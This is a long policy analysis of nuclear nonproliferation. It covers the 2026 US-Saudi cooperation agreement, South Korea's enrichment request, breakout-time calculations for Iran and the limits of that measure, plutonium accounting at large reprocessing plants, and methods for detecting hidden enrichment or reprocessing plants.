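The administration says the agreement serves both trade and security. The Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) quotes Wright as promising "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation", but the terms are weaker than those the Emirates accepted. The agreement is easier to defend when compared with the likely alternative, a Saudi purchase from another country. Saudi Arabia had invited Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid for its first reactors, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio argues that the deal keeps American adversaries out of the programme. The United States would also have more influence over later Saudi decisions as a supplier than if it had refused to take part.

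Senator Jeff Merkley, the Oregon Democrat leading the opposition, replies that Russia and China also support the Additional Protocol. This doesn't show that they would require it as a condition of sale, and Russia is building reactors in Egypt, which has never adopted it. But the risk of losing a reactor contract is a poor reason to offer enrichment, since there is no sign that Russia or China had offered Saudi Arabia an enrichment plant, and Viski found no precedent for an open sale to a newcomer.

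Defenders of the deal can cite Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, who has called its inspection provisions satisfactory even without the Additional Protocol, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*. Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, said that IAEA monitoring would reveal anything improper. His confidence is reasonable for an American-built plant under regular inspection, but not for a hidden one. Governments negotiated the Additional Protocol in 1997 because of the earlier discoveries of hidden nuclear work in Iraq and North Korea.

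Critics also point to Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's statement in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow "as soon as possible". Saudi Arabia belongs to the NPT, and there is no evidence that it has broken its obligations, but the statement makes it harder to treat an enrichment plant as purely commercial. Several senators of both parties asked why the United States, after going to war alongside Israel partly to destroy Iran's nuclear programme, would help a rival of Iran acquire the same technology. Davenport adds that it is unclear how the United States would secure an enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia during a conflict.

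The most serious objection is the likely effect on other buyers. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, predicts that Iran, the Emirates, Egypt and Turkey will "accept nothing less", and he says the administration is preparing up to 20 more nuclear agreements. His prediction about the Emirates has a basis in that country's own agreement. For the others it is speculation, though any government negotiating with Washington can now cite the Saudi terms. Markey goes too far in claiming that every American agreement since 1997 has included the Additional Protocol. The United States concluded agreements with Argentina and Brazil without it shortly after the protocol was negotiated, and India had no Additional Protocol when it negotiated its agreement.

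Some proposals would keep the agreement but tighten it. Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, wants extensive verification at all possible Saudi nuclear sites and a regional fuel cycle for the Gulf, according to the EFI Foundation's *Moniz in The Economist Assessing U.S-Saudi Nuclear Deal*. A shared plant would make it harder for one government to seize the product without the others noticing, but Gulf governments would have to agree on where to build it. Markey and Merkley have asked for a written promise that no enrichment technology will go to Saudi Arabia without a second vote in Congress. By early December the administration had not made that promise.

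### Congress and the December deadline

President Trump sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August 2026, which began a 90-day review. Because the law counts only certain days, the review was due to end on 14 December according to the Associated Press, or 13 December according to Jewish Insider's *Merkley, Markey move to force vote on Saudi nuclear deal*. An agreement can enter into force after the review unless both chambers pass a resolution of disapproval, which the president can veto.

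Merkley and Markey introduced one in the Senate on 15 October. They expected a vote on 3 or 8 December, and congressional aides thought it would be close. The result could embarrass the administration but was unlikely to stop the agreement. Merkley said the House could not vote in time, and neither party's aides expected enough votes to override a veto. No Senate result had been publicly reported by 4 December, and the agreement had not taken effect.

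The politics had changed quickly. As a senator, Rubio had worked with Markey on a bill to require Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol and give up enrichment and reprocessing. In November 2025 Jim Risch, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said that any Saudi agreement should meet the gold standard, according to the Arms Control Association. A year later he was telling hesitant Republicans that the safeguards were sufficient.

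After the review ends, the two governments must still exchange letters before cooperation can start. Trump has said the agreement is "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab countries established relations with Israel. The text sent to Congress does not include that condition, and Saudi Arabia has long insisted on a path to a Palestinian state first. Trump has also denied that the agreement allows enrichment, although the text leaves room for American approval of it later.

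Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections and take control in January. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published on 3 December by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, expected the agreement to take effect that month but said the new Congress could make it hard to carry out.

### South Korea's request

South Korea wants American consent to enrich uranium and reprocess used fuel itself. The United States could consent without supplying any technology. The two countries' cooperation agreement gives the United States a say over what South Korea does with American-supplied nuclear material and with fuel used in reactors based on American technology. The suppliers' guidelines would not prevent South Korea from enriching or reprocessing in plants it developed itself.

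South Korea's industrial case is stronger than Saudi Arabia's. Its reactors could use most of the output of a large enrichment plant, and its power stations are running short of storage space for used fuel. It also has an Additional Protocol. After the protocol took effect in 2004, the government disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000, in one experiment to 77%. The episode counts against South Korea's record, but it also shows how the protocol can reveal undeclared work.

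The proliferation objection is that South Korea might build nuclear weapons if it lost confidence in American protection. In repeated opinion polls, a majority of South Koreans have supported having a national nuclear weapon. In 1992 the two Koreas promised each other to have neither enrichment nor reprocessing plants. North Korea broke that promise and now has a nuclear arsenal, and South Korean critics see little reason to remain bound by it.

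The current agreement between the United States and South Korea, which took effect in 2015 and lasts 20 years, lets the two governments agree on enrichment below 20% after consulting through a joint commission. It also permits some early stages of research on pyroprocessing, a method of recycling used fuel that keeps plutonium mixed with other heavy elements. It does not give South Korea general permission to enrich or reprocess. In a joint statement of November 2025, the United States said it supported a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, subject to American law and the existing agreement.

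That statement went further than earlier American positions, but it endorsed a process and left consent to later talks. In September 2026 the Carnegie Endowment said Washington had "opened the door" to both technologies for South Korea. The two governments would still have to agree on which facilities to allow, what IAEA safeguards to apply and whether reprocessing would include methods that yield separated plutonium.

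## How fast could a civilian plant make enough material for a bomb?

How much an enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia or South Korea would worry other governments depends partly on how quickly its owner could turn it to weapons. The usual measure is breakout time, counted to the first significant quantity of weapons-grade material. For enrichment, a simple division gives a first estimate:

breakout time = separative work still needed ÷ plant capacity

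Enrichment work is measured in separative work units (SWU), and a plant's capacity in SWU a year. The work remaining depends on the uranium the state starts with. By the calculation given earlier, producing one significant quantity at 90% enrichment takes about 5,360 SWU from natural uranium, but only about 1,280 SWU from reactor-grade uranium at 4.5%.

At the end of that time, the state has enriched gas. It still has to convert the gas to metal, shape a core, assemble the weapon and fit it to a missile or aircraft. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) reports that former American officials estimated this work would take about a year. A leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 estimated that Iran would need six months to produce the material and about two years to build a bomb. The IAEA's conversion times for HEU are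 much shorter, at days or weeks, because they leave out this preparation.

Governments concentrate on the material because they can measure it. Inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium. A state can more easily hide the later work of building the bomb, and outsiders struggle to judge how far that work has progressed.

### A plant that fuels one reactor

Enriching a year's fuel for a large reactor takes about 100,000 to 180,000 SWU, depending on how much fuel the reactor uses, how far the plant enriches it and how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in the waste. A plant with a capacity of 125,000 SWU a year could instead produce about 23 significant quantities a year from natural uranium, the first of them after 16 days. If it started with its own reactor-grade product, it could produce the first in less than four days, using 655 kg of uranium. One year's fuel for a large reactor contains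 about 37 times that amount.

As before, these figures leave out losses and the time to rearrange the machines. When the calculated time is only days, such delays probably make up most of the actual time.

The same arithmetic shows that even a small plant can be dangerous. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* calculates that Iran would have needed about 126,500 first-generation IR-1 centrifuges to fuel its one power reactor, at Bushehr. Making enough material for one bomb a year would take about a twenty-fifth as many. A supplier therefore gains little safety by selling a plant too small to be commercially useful.

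### How the 2015 agreement arrived at a year

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. American negotiators had instructions to lengthen Iran's breakout time to one year and keep it there for at least a decade, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). They could trade off the number and type of centrifuges, the size of the uranium stock and its enrichment level against one another. For example, allowing Iran a larger stock would have meant allowing it fewer centrifuges.

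Under the final terms, Iran could use 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges to enrich uranium up to 3.67% uranium-235, and could keep no more than 300 kg of the resulting hexafluoride. The Wisconsin Project calculates from the plant's production record that each IR-1 produces 0.79 SWU a year, while the Washington Institute, an American think tank, gives a range of up to 1 SWU. The permitted centrifuges could therefore produce about 4,000 to 5,060 SWU a year.

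The permitted stock contained about 203 kg of uranium, which Iran would already have used about 950 SWU to enrich. That would leave about 4,400 SWU to produce one significant quantity, which would take ten and a half months at the higher of the two capacities and just over 13 months at the lower. The Obama administration estimated about 12 months, and Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence under President Trump, gave a similar estimate in January 2019.

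The Wisconsin Project's estimates show how much a stock of enriched uranium shortens the time needed to make material for a bomb. They assume a bomb that needs about 4,000 SWU, which is less than it takes to produce the IAEA's significant quantity.

| IR-1 centrifuges in use | Starting from natural uranium | Starting from low-enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 (Iran in October 2015) | 6.8 months | 1.6 months |
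| 5,060 (the agreement's limit) | 12 months | 2.9 months |

Cutting the number of centrifuges without reducing the stock would have lengthened the time from 1.6 months to only 2.9 months. The limit on the stock lengthened it more, because it held Iran to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, less than the roughly 1,050 kg that the Wisconsin Project thought necessary for one bomb. Iran had about 8,300 kg in November 2015.

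The one-year breakout time would not have lasted, because the agreement relaxed its limits in stages and would eventually have let Iran install better machines. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* puts the output of two of Iran's advanced models, the IR-2m and the IR-4, at an estimated 3 to 5 SWU a year per machine. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculated that breakout time would fall to about ten weeks in the agreement's thirteenth year and to less than three weeks in the sixteenth, even if Iran obeyed every rule.

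The agreement broke down long before then. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. By June 2020 the Arms Control Association estimated the breakout time at three to six months. In February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out its commitments altogether, and it began to accumulate HEU that year.

### Iran's stock on 13 June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear plants on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimates Iran's uranium stock on 13 June. The next table converts the gaseous part of that stock into significant quantities. The totals are maximums because the table treats all the uranium in each category as enriched to the category's upper limit, ignores losses and, as before, assumes that the plant lowers the enrichment of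 the leftover uranium only to the natural level.

| Enriched up to | Uranium held | Significant quantities, if enriched to 90% | SWU still needed for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 1.2 | 2,090 |
| 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 10.4 | 1,200 |
| 20% | 184.1 kg | 1.4 | 430 |
| 60% | 440.9 kg | 10.5 | 110 |

The last row has caused the most concern. The 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or just over ten significant quantities of 25 kg each. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has said it could be enough for as many as ten bombs.

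An operator willing to waste some of the uranium could cut the work to about 60 SWU per significant quantity and still get about nine significant quantities from the same stock. Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges installed in June 2025. Even at 1 SWU a year each, they could do 60 SWU in just over a day. A hidden plant with 200 advanced centrifuges, at 4 SWU a year each, would take about four weeks.

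Under the IAEA's classification, Iran's 60% uranium was already direct-use material, meaning it could be used in a weapon without further enrichment. Breakout time measures the time needed to reach weapons grade, so it is above zero even for a state that already holds ten significant quantities of direct-use material. A weapon made from 60% uranium would need more uranium and be heavier than one made from weapons-grade uranium, so a state would have a reason to enrich further but might not do so.

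### What the IAEA can say after two wars

Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026). The agency estimated the remaining 8 kg from Iran's declarations and the plants' operating records. The total is therefore reliable, but only for one day in June 2025.

The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of that month, and Iran suspended cooperation in July. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, starting a second war that had not formally ended by late November. Inspectors have since returned to the Bushehr power station, but not to any enrichment plant. In June 2026 the IAEA wrote that it could not provide "any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts" of the enriched uranium.

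The position had not improved by 13 November, when the agency sent its next report to governments. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* quotes Grossi's conclusion that the IAEA was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. The agency has not found that Iran diverted the uranium, but it lacks the evidence to rule this out for material it would normally check every month.

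Grossi told the Associated Press in April that much of the stock was probably still at Isfahan (The Times of Israel, *UN nuclear chief*, 2026). Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in a tunnel complex there. Grossi told reporters at the United Nations that inspectors sealed about 440 kg of uranium on their last visit (UN News, 2026). Satellite images have shown regular vehicle traffic near the tunnel entrance, but they cannot show what the vehicles carried.

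If the seals are intact, inspectors could resolve much of the uncertainty about the uranium within a few visits. The uncertainty about centrifuges is harder to resolve. Inspectors have had no access to the workshops that make them since February 2021, and the IAEA says it cannot reconstruct how many Iran has produced. The Institute for Science and International Security, a private American group, concluded that the 2025 strikes had destroyed or disabled all of the nearly 22,000 machines at the three known sites, according to Iran International. It saw "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at those plants. That conclusion does not cover machines that Iran may have kept elsewhere, or the Isfahan plant it declared in June 2025, which Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes as still uninspected.

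Nobody outside Iran can therefore calculate its breakout time with any confidence. If the 60% uranium survives and Iran can reach it, very little further enrichment is needed, but Iran could have anywhere from no usable centrifuges to a few hundred or more.

Iran and the Western powers disagree about who is responsible for the IAEA losing track of the material. At the agency's board meeting in November, the Iranian ambassador, Reza Najafi, blamed "massive unlawful military attacks", according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical obstacle prevented inspections and accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end 'stonewalling' on nuclear site inspections*. Both accounts are partly right, because the attacks interrupted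 the inspections and Iran's refusal has kept them from resuming. The board had already referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years, according to Arab News. Iran says it still accepts its obligations under the NPT.

### Counting plutonium at a large plant

Breakout time means little for a reprocessing plant, because a commercial one separates plutonium every day it runs. Japan's plant at Rokkasho has a design capacity of 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. At 1% plutonium, that fuel contains about 8 tonnes of plutonium, or 1,000 significant quantities. At full capacity, the plant would separate one significant quantity in less than nine hours. Construction began in 1993, and the owner has postponed completion more than 20 times.

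Inspectors at such a plant have difficulty noticing a small loss from a very large flow. They draw up a balance for each accounting period by adding the plutonium that came in to the amount present at the start, then subtracting what went out and what remains at the end. If nobody has taken anything and every measurement is perfect, the result is zero. In practice it never is, because plutonium sticks to pipes and tanks, some leaves with the waste, and every instrument has an error. Even the amount coming in is only a calculated figure until the plant has dissolved the fuel and technicians can sample it.

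If the combined error is 1% of a year's flow, it amounts to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. An 80 kg shortfall could then result from theft or from measurement error alone. Inspectors cannot raise an alarm at every shortfall, because half of all balances would come out short even if nothing had been stolen.

Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 80 kg. To limit false alarms to 5%, inspectors would set the threshold at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. For them to have a 95% chance of detecting a real loss, it would have to be another 1.645 standard deviations above the threshold. The total is about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities. Diverting one significant quantity, 8 kg, would change the result by a tenth of a standard deviation.

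More frequent balances help only to a limited extent. In a month the plant would handle about 667 kg of plutonium, so a 1% error is 6.7 kg and the reliably detectable loss falls to 22 kg, a little under three significant quantities. A patient diverter could take much less than that each month. If the monthly errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the total error over a year is only about 23 kg. But an instrument that always reads 1% too high makes the same error every month, so the yearly error returns to 80 kg. Better calibration can reduce this kind of error, but more measurements with the same instrument cannot.

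Inspectors therefore supplement the material balance with cameras, seals and instruments that follow the solutions through the plant, and they stay on site while it runs. A diverter would have to remove plutonium without any of these systems detecting it, which is much harder than staying within the measurement error. This makes secret diversion risky for a government that wants to remain in good standing, but it would not slow down one that expelled the inspectors and kept the plutonium.

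At the end of 2024, Japan owned about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, or some 5,500 significant quantities. Most of it was in Britain and France, which had reprocessed Japanese fuel, but between 8 and 9 tonnes were in Japan. The plutonium in Japan alone amounts to more than 1,000 significant quantities, a hundred times what Iran's 60% uranium would yield. The plutonium is mostly reactor-grade, and its usefulness in weapons is disputed. Even so, it is direct-use material that Japan already holds, so there is no breakout time to measure.

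### What breakout time leaves out

The contrast between Japan and Iran shows the most important limitation of breakout time, which is that it measures what a state could do with its plants and stocks but does not measure what its government intends. Iran's own record also shows this. Its breakout time fell from a year to between three and six months after May 2019, yet the US State Department reported in June 2020 that Iran was not carrying out the key work needed to design and develop a weapon.

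One significant quantity is also an odd endpoint for measuring breakout time. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) argues that producing material for one bomb would not be much of an achievement in a real breakout attempt. The Arms Control Association, which supported the 2015 agreement, agrees. A state with one untested weapon would face all the penalties of breaking out with very little to deter its enemies. If it waited until it had material for several weapons, other governments would have more time to respond.

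That objection was strong under the 2015 limits, when Iran would have needed years to produce material for a small arsenal. It is much weaker for a state with a large stock of uranium near weapons grade. Iran could quickly make nine significant quantities from its 60% uranium, using about 560 SWU in total. The centrifuges permitted in 2015 could do that much enrichment in less than two months.

The estimates also depend on assumptions that the people who use them often leave unstated. The Wisconsin Project assumes 16 kg of weapons-grade uranium in a finished bomb and cites experts who think Iran might manage with 7 kg. The IAEA's figure corresponds to nearly 28 kg. Estimates of Iran's breakout time before the negotiations therefore range from "weeks" in Defense One to two or three months in the Arms Control Association's account. Two published figures may differ by a few weeks only because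 they rest on different assumptions about the bomb or the centrifuges.

Most calculations also assume that the state uses every machine and all its material at plants that inspectors already watch. That is the fastest route, but also the easiest to detect. A state might prefer a slower route at a secret site, where the relevant time is how long it could work unnoticed. The 2015 agreement addressed this danger through inspections of centrifuge workshops and uranium mines, but the one-year figure did not account for them.

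Despite these faults, negotiators had good reason to use breakout time, because it let them compare a limit on centrifuges with a limit on uranium, which they could not have done by judging a state's intentions. It is much better suited to comparing two proposals under the same assumptions than to serving as a countdown to a weapon. The Arms Control Association warns that treating it as a countdown can encourage military strikes, because doing so suggests that others must stop a state before it has its first significant quantity.

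### Does being close to a bomb protect a state?

Nuclear latency is the ability to build a weapon fairly quickly without having built one. A government might value it because enemies may hesitate to attack a state that could respond by making a bomb, and because the state avoids the sanctions and isolation that an actual weapon would bring. The opposing argument is that latency gives enemies a reason to strike before the state builds a weapon, since they fear it as they would a nuclear arsenal but it has no weapon with which to retaliate.

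Iran's experience supports the second argument. It accumulated HEU for four years but stopped short of building a weapon, and its enemies attacked it twice in nine months. During the second war, the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) wrote in *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium* (2026) that events seemed to illustrate the "folly" of maintaining threshold status, and that Iran now had to choose between limiting its nuclear ambitions and restarting work on a weapon.

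But one country's experience cannot establish a rule. Israel and the United States had many other quarrels with Iran, and the attacks might have come earlier if Iran had been less able to respond. Israel also bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no enrichment plant, so a state does not have to be close to a bomb to be attacked. Japan has far more direct-use material than Iran and has not been attacked, but it is an American ally that accepts full IAEA inspection. A fair test would have to separate the effect of the plants from the effects of alliances, rivalries and suspicion, because governments that fear attack are also more likely to seek the ability to build a bomb quickly.

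The timing of an attack may matter more than the average effect. If a state has a small enrichment plant and no stock, bombing can largely destroy the target. Once the state has several hundred kilograms of HEU in containers that trucks can move, an attacker may destroy the plant but lose track of the material, as happened in Iran. The Arms Control Association warned in 2020 that military action would only delay the programme and might persuade Iran to build a weapon to deter further strikes. By November 2026 there was no public evidence that Iran had decided to build one, and inspectors lacked the access to check.

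## Can a hidden plant be found?

The chance of detecting a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant from outside depends heavily on its technology. Reprocessing releases a radioactive gas that instruments can sometimes detect more than 100 km away, while a centrifuge plant releases almost nothing. In the best-known cases of secret enrichment, the first clue came from defectors, exiles, intelligence services or the country's own government.

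### What each kind of plant gives off

Older enrichment plants were hard to overlook. Gaseous diffusion repeatedly forces uranium hexafluoride through porous barriers, and its compressors use about 2,400 kWh of electricity per SWU, nearly all of which becomes heat. Centrifuges use about 50 kWh per SWU. Making one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium a year from natural uranium takes about 5,360 SWU, which requires a constant 1,500 kW with diffusion and 31 kW with centrifuges, the latter being roughly what a few dozen homes use. Every country that built a new enrichment plant in the three decades before 2007 chose centrifuges, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2007* (2007). Laser enrichment might take up even less space.

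From above, a centrifuge plant looks like any other industrial building and has no distinctive heat pattern. Very little gas escapes, because most of its pipes run below atmospheric pressure and a leak draws air in. Kemp wrote in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols* (2008) that there was no publicly known way to identify such a plant from more than a few kilometres away.

Kemp's later work shows that an enrichment plant can release very little uranium. *Source Terms for Routine UF6 Emissions* (2010) used Urenco's records from its British site at Capenhurst, where the typical release was 0.015 grams of uranium per 1,000 SWU. At that rate, a plant making one significant quantity a year would release about 0.08 grams annually. Kemp cautioned against generalising from a single site, and the newest plant there released far less than the older ones.

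Reprocessing is different because it begins by cutting open used fuel, which releases fission gases. The most useful to inspectors is krypton-85, a radioactive gas with a half-life of 10.8 years. Schoeppner (2018), in *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing*, reports that fuel containing 8 kg of weapons-grade plutonium may hold about 7.5 grams of krypton-85. Ordinary filters catch nearly all the plutonium dust and most of the iodine, but krypton passes through because it hardly reacts with anything, and rain does not wash it out of the air. Radioactive xenon, a similar gas, decays within days or weeks, so it is gone before anyone opens the fuel.

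The difference is greater in radioactivity than in weight. Those 7.5 grams of krypton-85 undergo about 110 trillion decays a second, while 0.08 grams of natural uranium undergo about 2,000. Ordinary dust also contains natural uranium, whereas nearly all the krypton-85 in the air comes from human activity.

The plutonium route also involves a reactor, which analysts can usually identify in satellite images by its shape, its heat and the traffic around it. A state without a secret reactor must divert or import used fuel. The reprocessing plant is harder to spot. Its thick shielding walls may show during construction, but once complete it can look like other industrial buildings. Israel destroyed a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria in 2007, and the IAEA confirmed in 2011 that the site had housed a reactor. Nobody has identified the plant that would have extracted its plutonium.

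### How far krypton-85 can be traced

American and British aircraft collected air over the Soviet Union in the 1950s to measure krypton-85 and estimate Soviet plutonium production from it. In the 1980s independent scientists made a similar estimate from published atmospheric measurements. They subtracted the krypton from known American reprocessing, corrected for decay and attributed most of the rest to the Soviet Union. Both methods estimated the output of a large national programme, and finding a small plant at an unknown location is much harder.

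Martin Kalinowski and colleagues tested the range of detection with air samples taken around a German reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe in the 1980s. Schoeppner sets out the lowest rates of plutonium separation that they could have detected:

| Distance from the plant | Lowest detectable rate | Time to separate one significant quantity at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 km | 2 g a week | About 80 years |
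| 5 km | 40 g a week | About 4 years |
| 40 km | 200 g a week | About 9 months |
| 130 km | 1,000 g a week | About 2 months |

A sample could reveal these rates in good conditions. Even at 4 kg a week, a weekly sample had about a 70% chance of revealing the plant at 5 km and a 15% chance at 130 km. Local weather matters too. At 60 km from Japan's Tokai plant, the lowest detectable rate was 6.3 kg a week, more than six times the lowest detectable rate at twice that distance from Karlsruhe.

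Decades of reprocessing have also left krypton-85 throughout the atmosphere. Schöppner, Walker and Glaser (2015) put the background at about 1.5 becquerels (decays per second) per cubic metre of air in the northern hemisphere and 1.3 in the southern. A plume from a hidden plant has to stand out against this background and against fresh releases from known plants. Schoeppner calculates the area over which a plume would stand out.

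| Plutonium separated | Time for one significant quantity | Detectable area today | Detectable area 30 years after all releases stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 g a day | 1 year | 850 to 1,800 km² | 18,000 to 19,000 km² |
| 270 g a day | 1 month | 23,000 to 25,000 km² | 260,000 to 275,000 km² |
| 1,100 g a day | 1 week | 120,000 to 125,000 km² | 970,000 to 1,200,000 km² |

A fixed network would need stations about 300 km apart, or hundreds of them for Europe alone. Schoeppner therefore proposes taking air samples at random places. If the detectable area is a and the search area is A, the chance that at least one of n samples falls inside the plume is

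P = 1 − (1 − a/A)ⁿ

For a plant separating one significant quantity a month, somewhere in 10 million km² (about the size of China), a/A is 0.0023. A 90% chance of detection then requires about 1,000 samples, or 33 a day for a month. Schoeppner estimates about 50 a day for this plant, and 150 a day for one that takes a year to separate the same amount. The slower plant gives inspectors more time, but its plume is so small that they need more samples each day.

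Two years earlier, Schoeppner and Glaser were less hopeful in *Present and future potential of krypton-85*. They concluded that a worldwide search could detect, at feasible cost, only plants separating at least one significant quantity a week. The later figures cover a single region, where analysts could also exclude land without roads or power. Both studies rest on computer models of the atmosphere, and nobody has tried the method on a secret plant.

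Even a known plant is hard to monitor from abroad. Schoeppner finds that krypton from North Korea's reprocessing plant at Yongbyon would rarely be detectable outside the country. Instruments in Pyongyang, about 100 km away, would detect it on about 15% of the days when the plant released gas. Russia and the United States placed detection equipment in the Russian embassy there in the 1990s, presumably to measure krypton.

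Declared reprocessing thus makes secret reprocessing harder to find, which is another drawback of reviving commercial reprocessing in the United States or starting Japan's large plant at Rokkasho. Schoeppner estimates that 30 years after all releases stopped, inspectors would need only a tenth as many samples. Britain's closure of its two reprocessing plants at Sellafield, in 2018 and 2022, allows a partial test in Europe. In *20 years of Krypton-85 measurements revisited*, Brander, Ross and colleagues are using German air samples to test whether they can distinguish sources while France's plant at La Hague is still running. They leave open whether they could identify a new plant.

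### Looking for the conversion plant instead

A centrifuge plant cannot run without uranium hexafluoride. If the IAEA tracks all the hexafluoride a country makes or imports, a secret enrichment plant needs either a black-market supply or a secret conversion plant. Conversion plants handle the material above atmospheric pressure and leak more of it than enrichment plants do, so Kemp suggested searching for them.

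Escaping uranium hexafluoride gas reacts with moisture to form tiny particles of uranyl fluoride. Inspectors would have to look for that compound, because unenriched uranium from a conversion plant has the same mixture of isotopes as uranium in ordinary dust. Kemp modelled a plant supplying enough material for 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year. He assumed that it leaked about 10 grams of hexafluoride a day, as an American plant had done in the 1960s, and used a weather model to simulate a release in Texas. In the simulation, 200 to 300 km from the plant, uranyl fluoride made up about one part per billion of the solids in typical city air. Many laboratory methods can detect between 0.1 and one part per billion, although Kemp could not name one certain to work on this compound.

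His result also assumed that there were no other conversion plants nearby and that the old American leak rate was realistic. His 2010 measurements undermine the second assumption. The 1960s plant lost 240 grams of uranium for every tonne it converted, while a modern American plant with a reputation for leaks lost about 16 grams and a well-run Canadian one less than 4. At the modern American plant's rate, the concentration at 200 to 300 km would fall to about 0.07 parts per billion, below the range Kemp considered. Detection may still work at shorter distances, because a newcomer's plant might leak more than an experienced company's and clean country air would make the particles easier to pick out.

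A serious accident would be much easier to detect, but inspectors cannot count on one happening. Kemp found only one complete release among about 11,600 cylinders filled at an American plant, and the small plant in his model would fill about one cylinder a year.

### What inspectors add

Inspectors can learn far more inside a building than any instrument can detect from outside. They wipe surfaces with small cloths, and laboratories search the dust for particles of uranium or plutonium and measure their isotopes. One particle of highly enriched uranium is enough to contradict a claim that a plant has only ever made reactor fuel. The IAEA began a worldwide programme of field trials in 1994. Two took place at the American enrichment plants at Paducah and Portsmouth, according to *Environmental monitoring for detection of uranium enrichment operations*.

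Samples had already proved that a North Korean declaration was incomplete. In 1992 North Korea said it had reprocessed fuel once, but the IAEA's analysis pointed to three campaigns, as *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019) recounts. Reprocessing removes americium from plutonium, and more forms steadily as plutonium-241 decays, so the amount of americium shows when the plutonium was separated. The samples could not show how much plutonium North Korea had, and it refused access to two sites where waste might have revealed the amount.

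Records of uranium supply offer another check. One significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium takes about six tonnes of natural uranium, so inspectors compare mine output, imports and deliveries with what each plant reports. This check depends on countries reporting their uranium fully, and in 2003 Iran acknowledged that it had imported almost two tonnes from China in 1991 without declaring it.

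The Additional Protocol's "complementary access" provisions let inspectors visit any building on a nuclear site, sometimes at two hours' notice. Inspectors can also ask to visit other locations to resolve a question or an inconsistency, and may take samples there. The protocol also allows sampling of air, soil and water over wide areas if the IAEA's board approves the arrangements, but the agency's routine work relies on swipe samples. Inspectors need to know where to go for all of these measures except wide-area sampling.

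Satellite images can suggest a location, particularly during construction, but they seldom show what is inside the building. Purchases are another clue. *Uranium Signatures* lists maraging steel, a very strong alloy for centrifuges, and the large magnets and power supplies used in electromagnetic enrichment. Individual governments collect most of this information, along with reports from defectors and intercepted messages, and decide what to pass to the IAEA.

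Intelligence can be wrong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States claimed that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges. IAEA inspectors, who had returned to Iraq, concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets and found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The inspectors were right, which is a good reason to have someone check intelligence on the ground.

### What the discoveries have in common

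The next table gives the main enrichment cases. The delays are approximate because governments and analysts disagree about when some of the work began.

| Site or programme | Work began | Became public | First public clue | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment | About 1982 | Mid-1991 | A defector's account | 9 years |
| Natanz, Iran | About 2000 (programme: 1985) | August 2002 | An exiled opposition group | 2 years (programme: 17) |
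| Fordow, Iran | 2006 or earlier | September 2009 | Western intelligence | 3 years or more |
| Yongbyon enrichment hall, North Korea | April 2009, by North Korea's account | November 2010 | North Korea showed it to visitors | 19 months |
| Kangson, North Korea | Early 2000s | 2018 | American intelligence and satellite images | About 15 years |

The IAEA inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material throughout the 1980s. According to *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards*, its inspectors missed the weapons programme even though some prototype equipment stood on the same site as plants they visited. Their job at the time was to check that declared material was still there, and they had little power to look inside neighbouring buildings.

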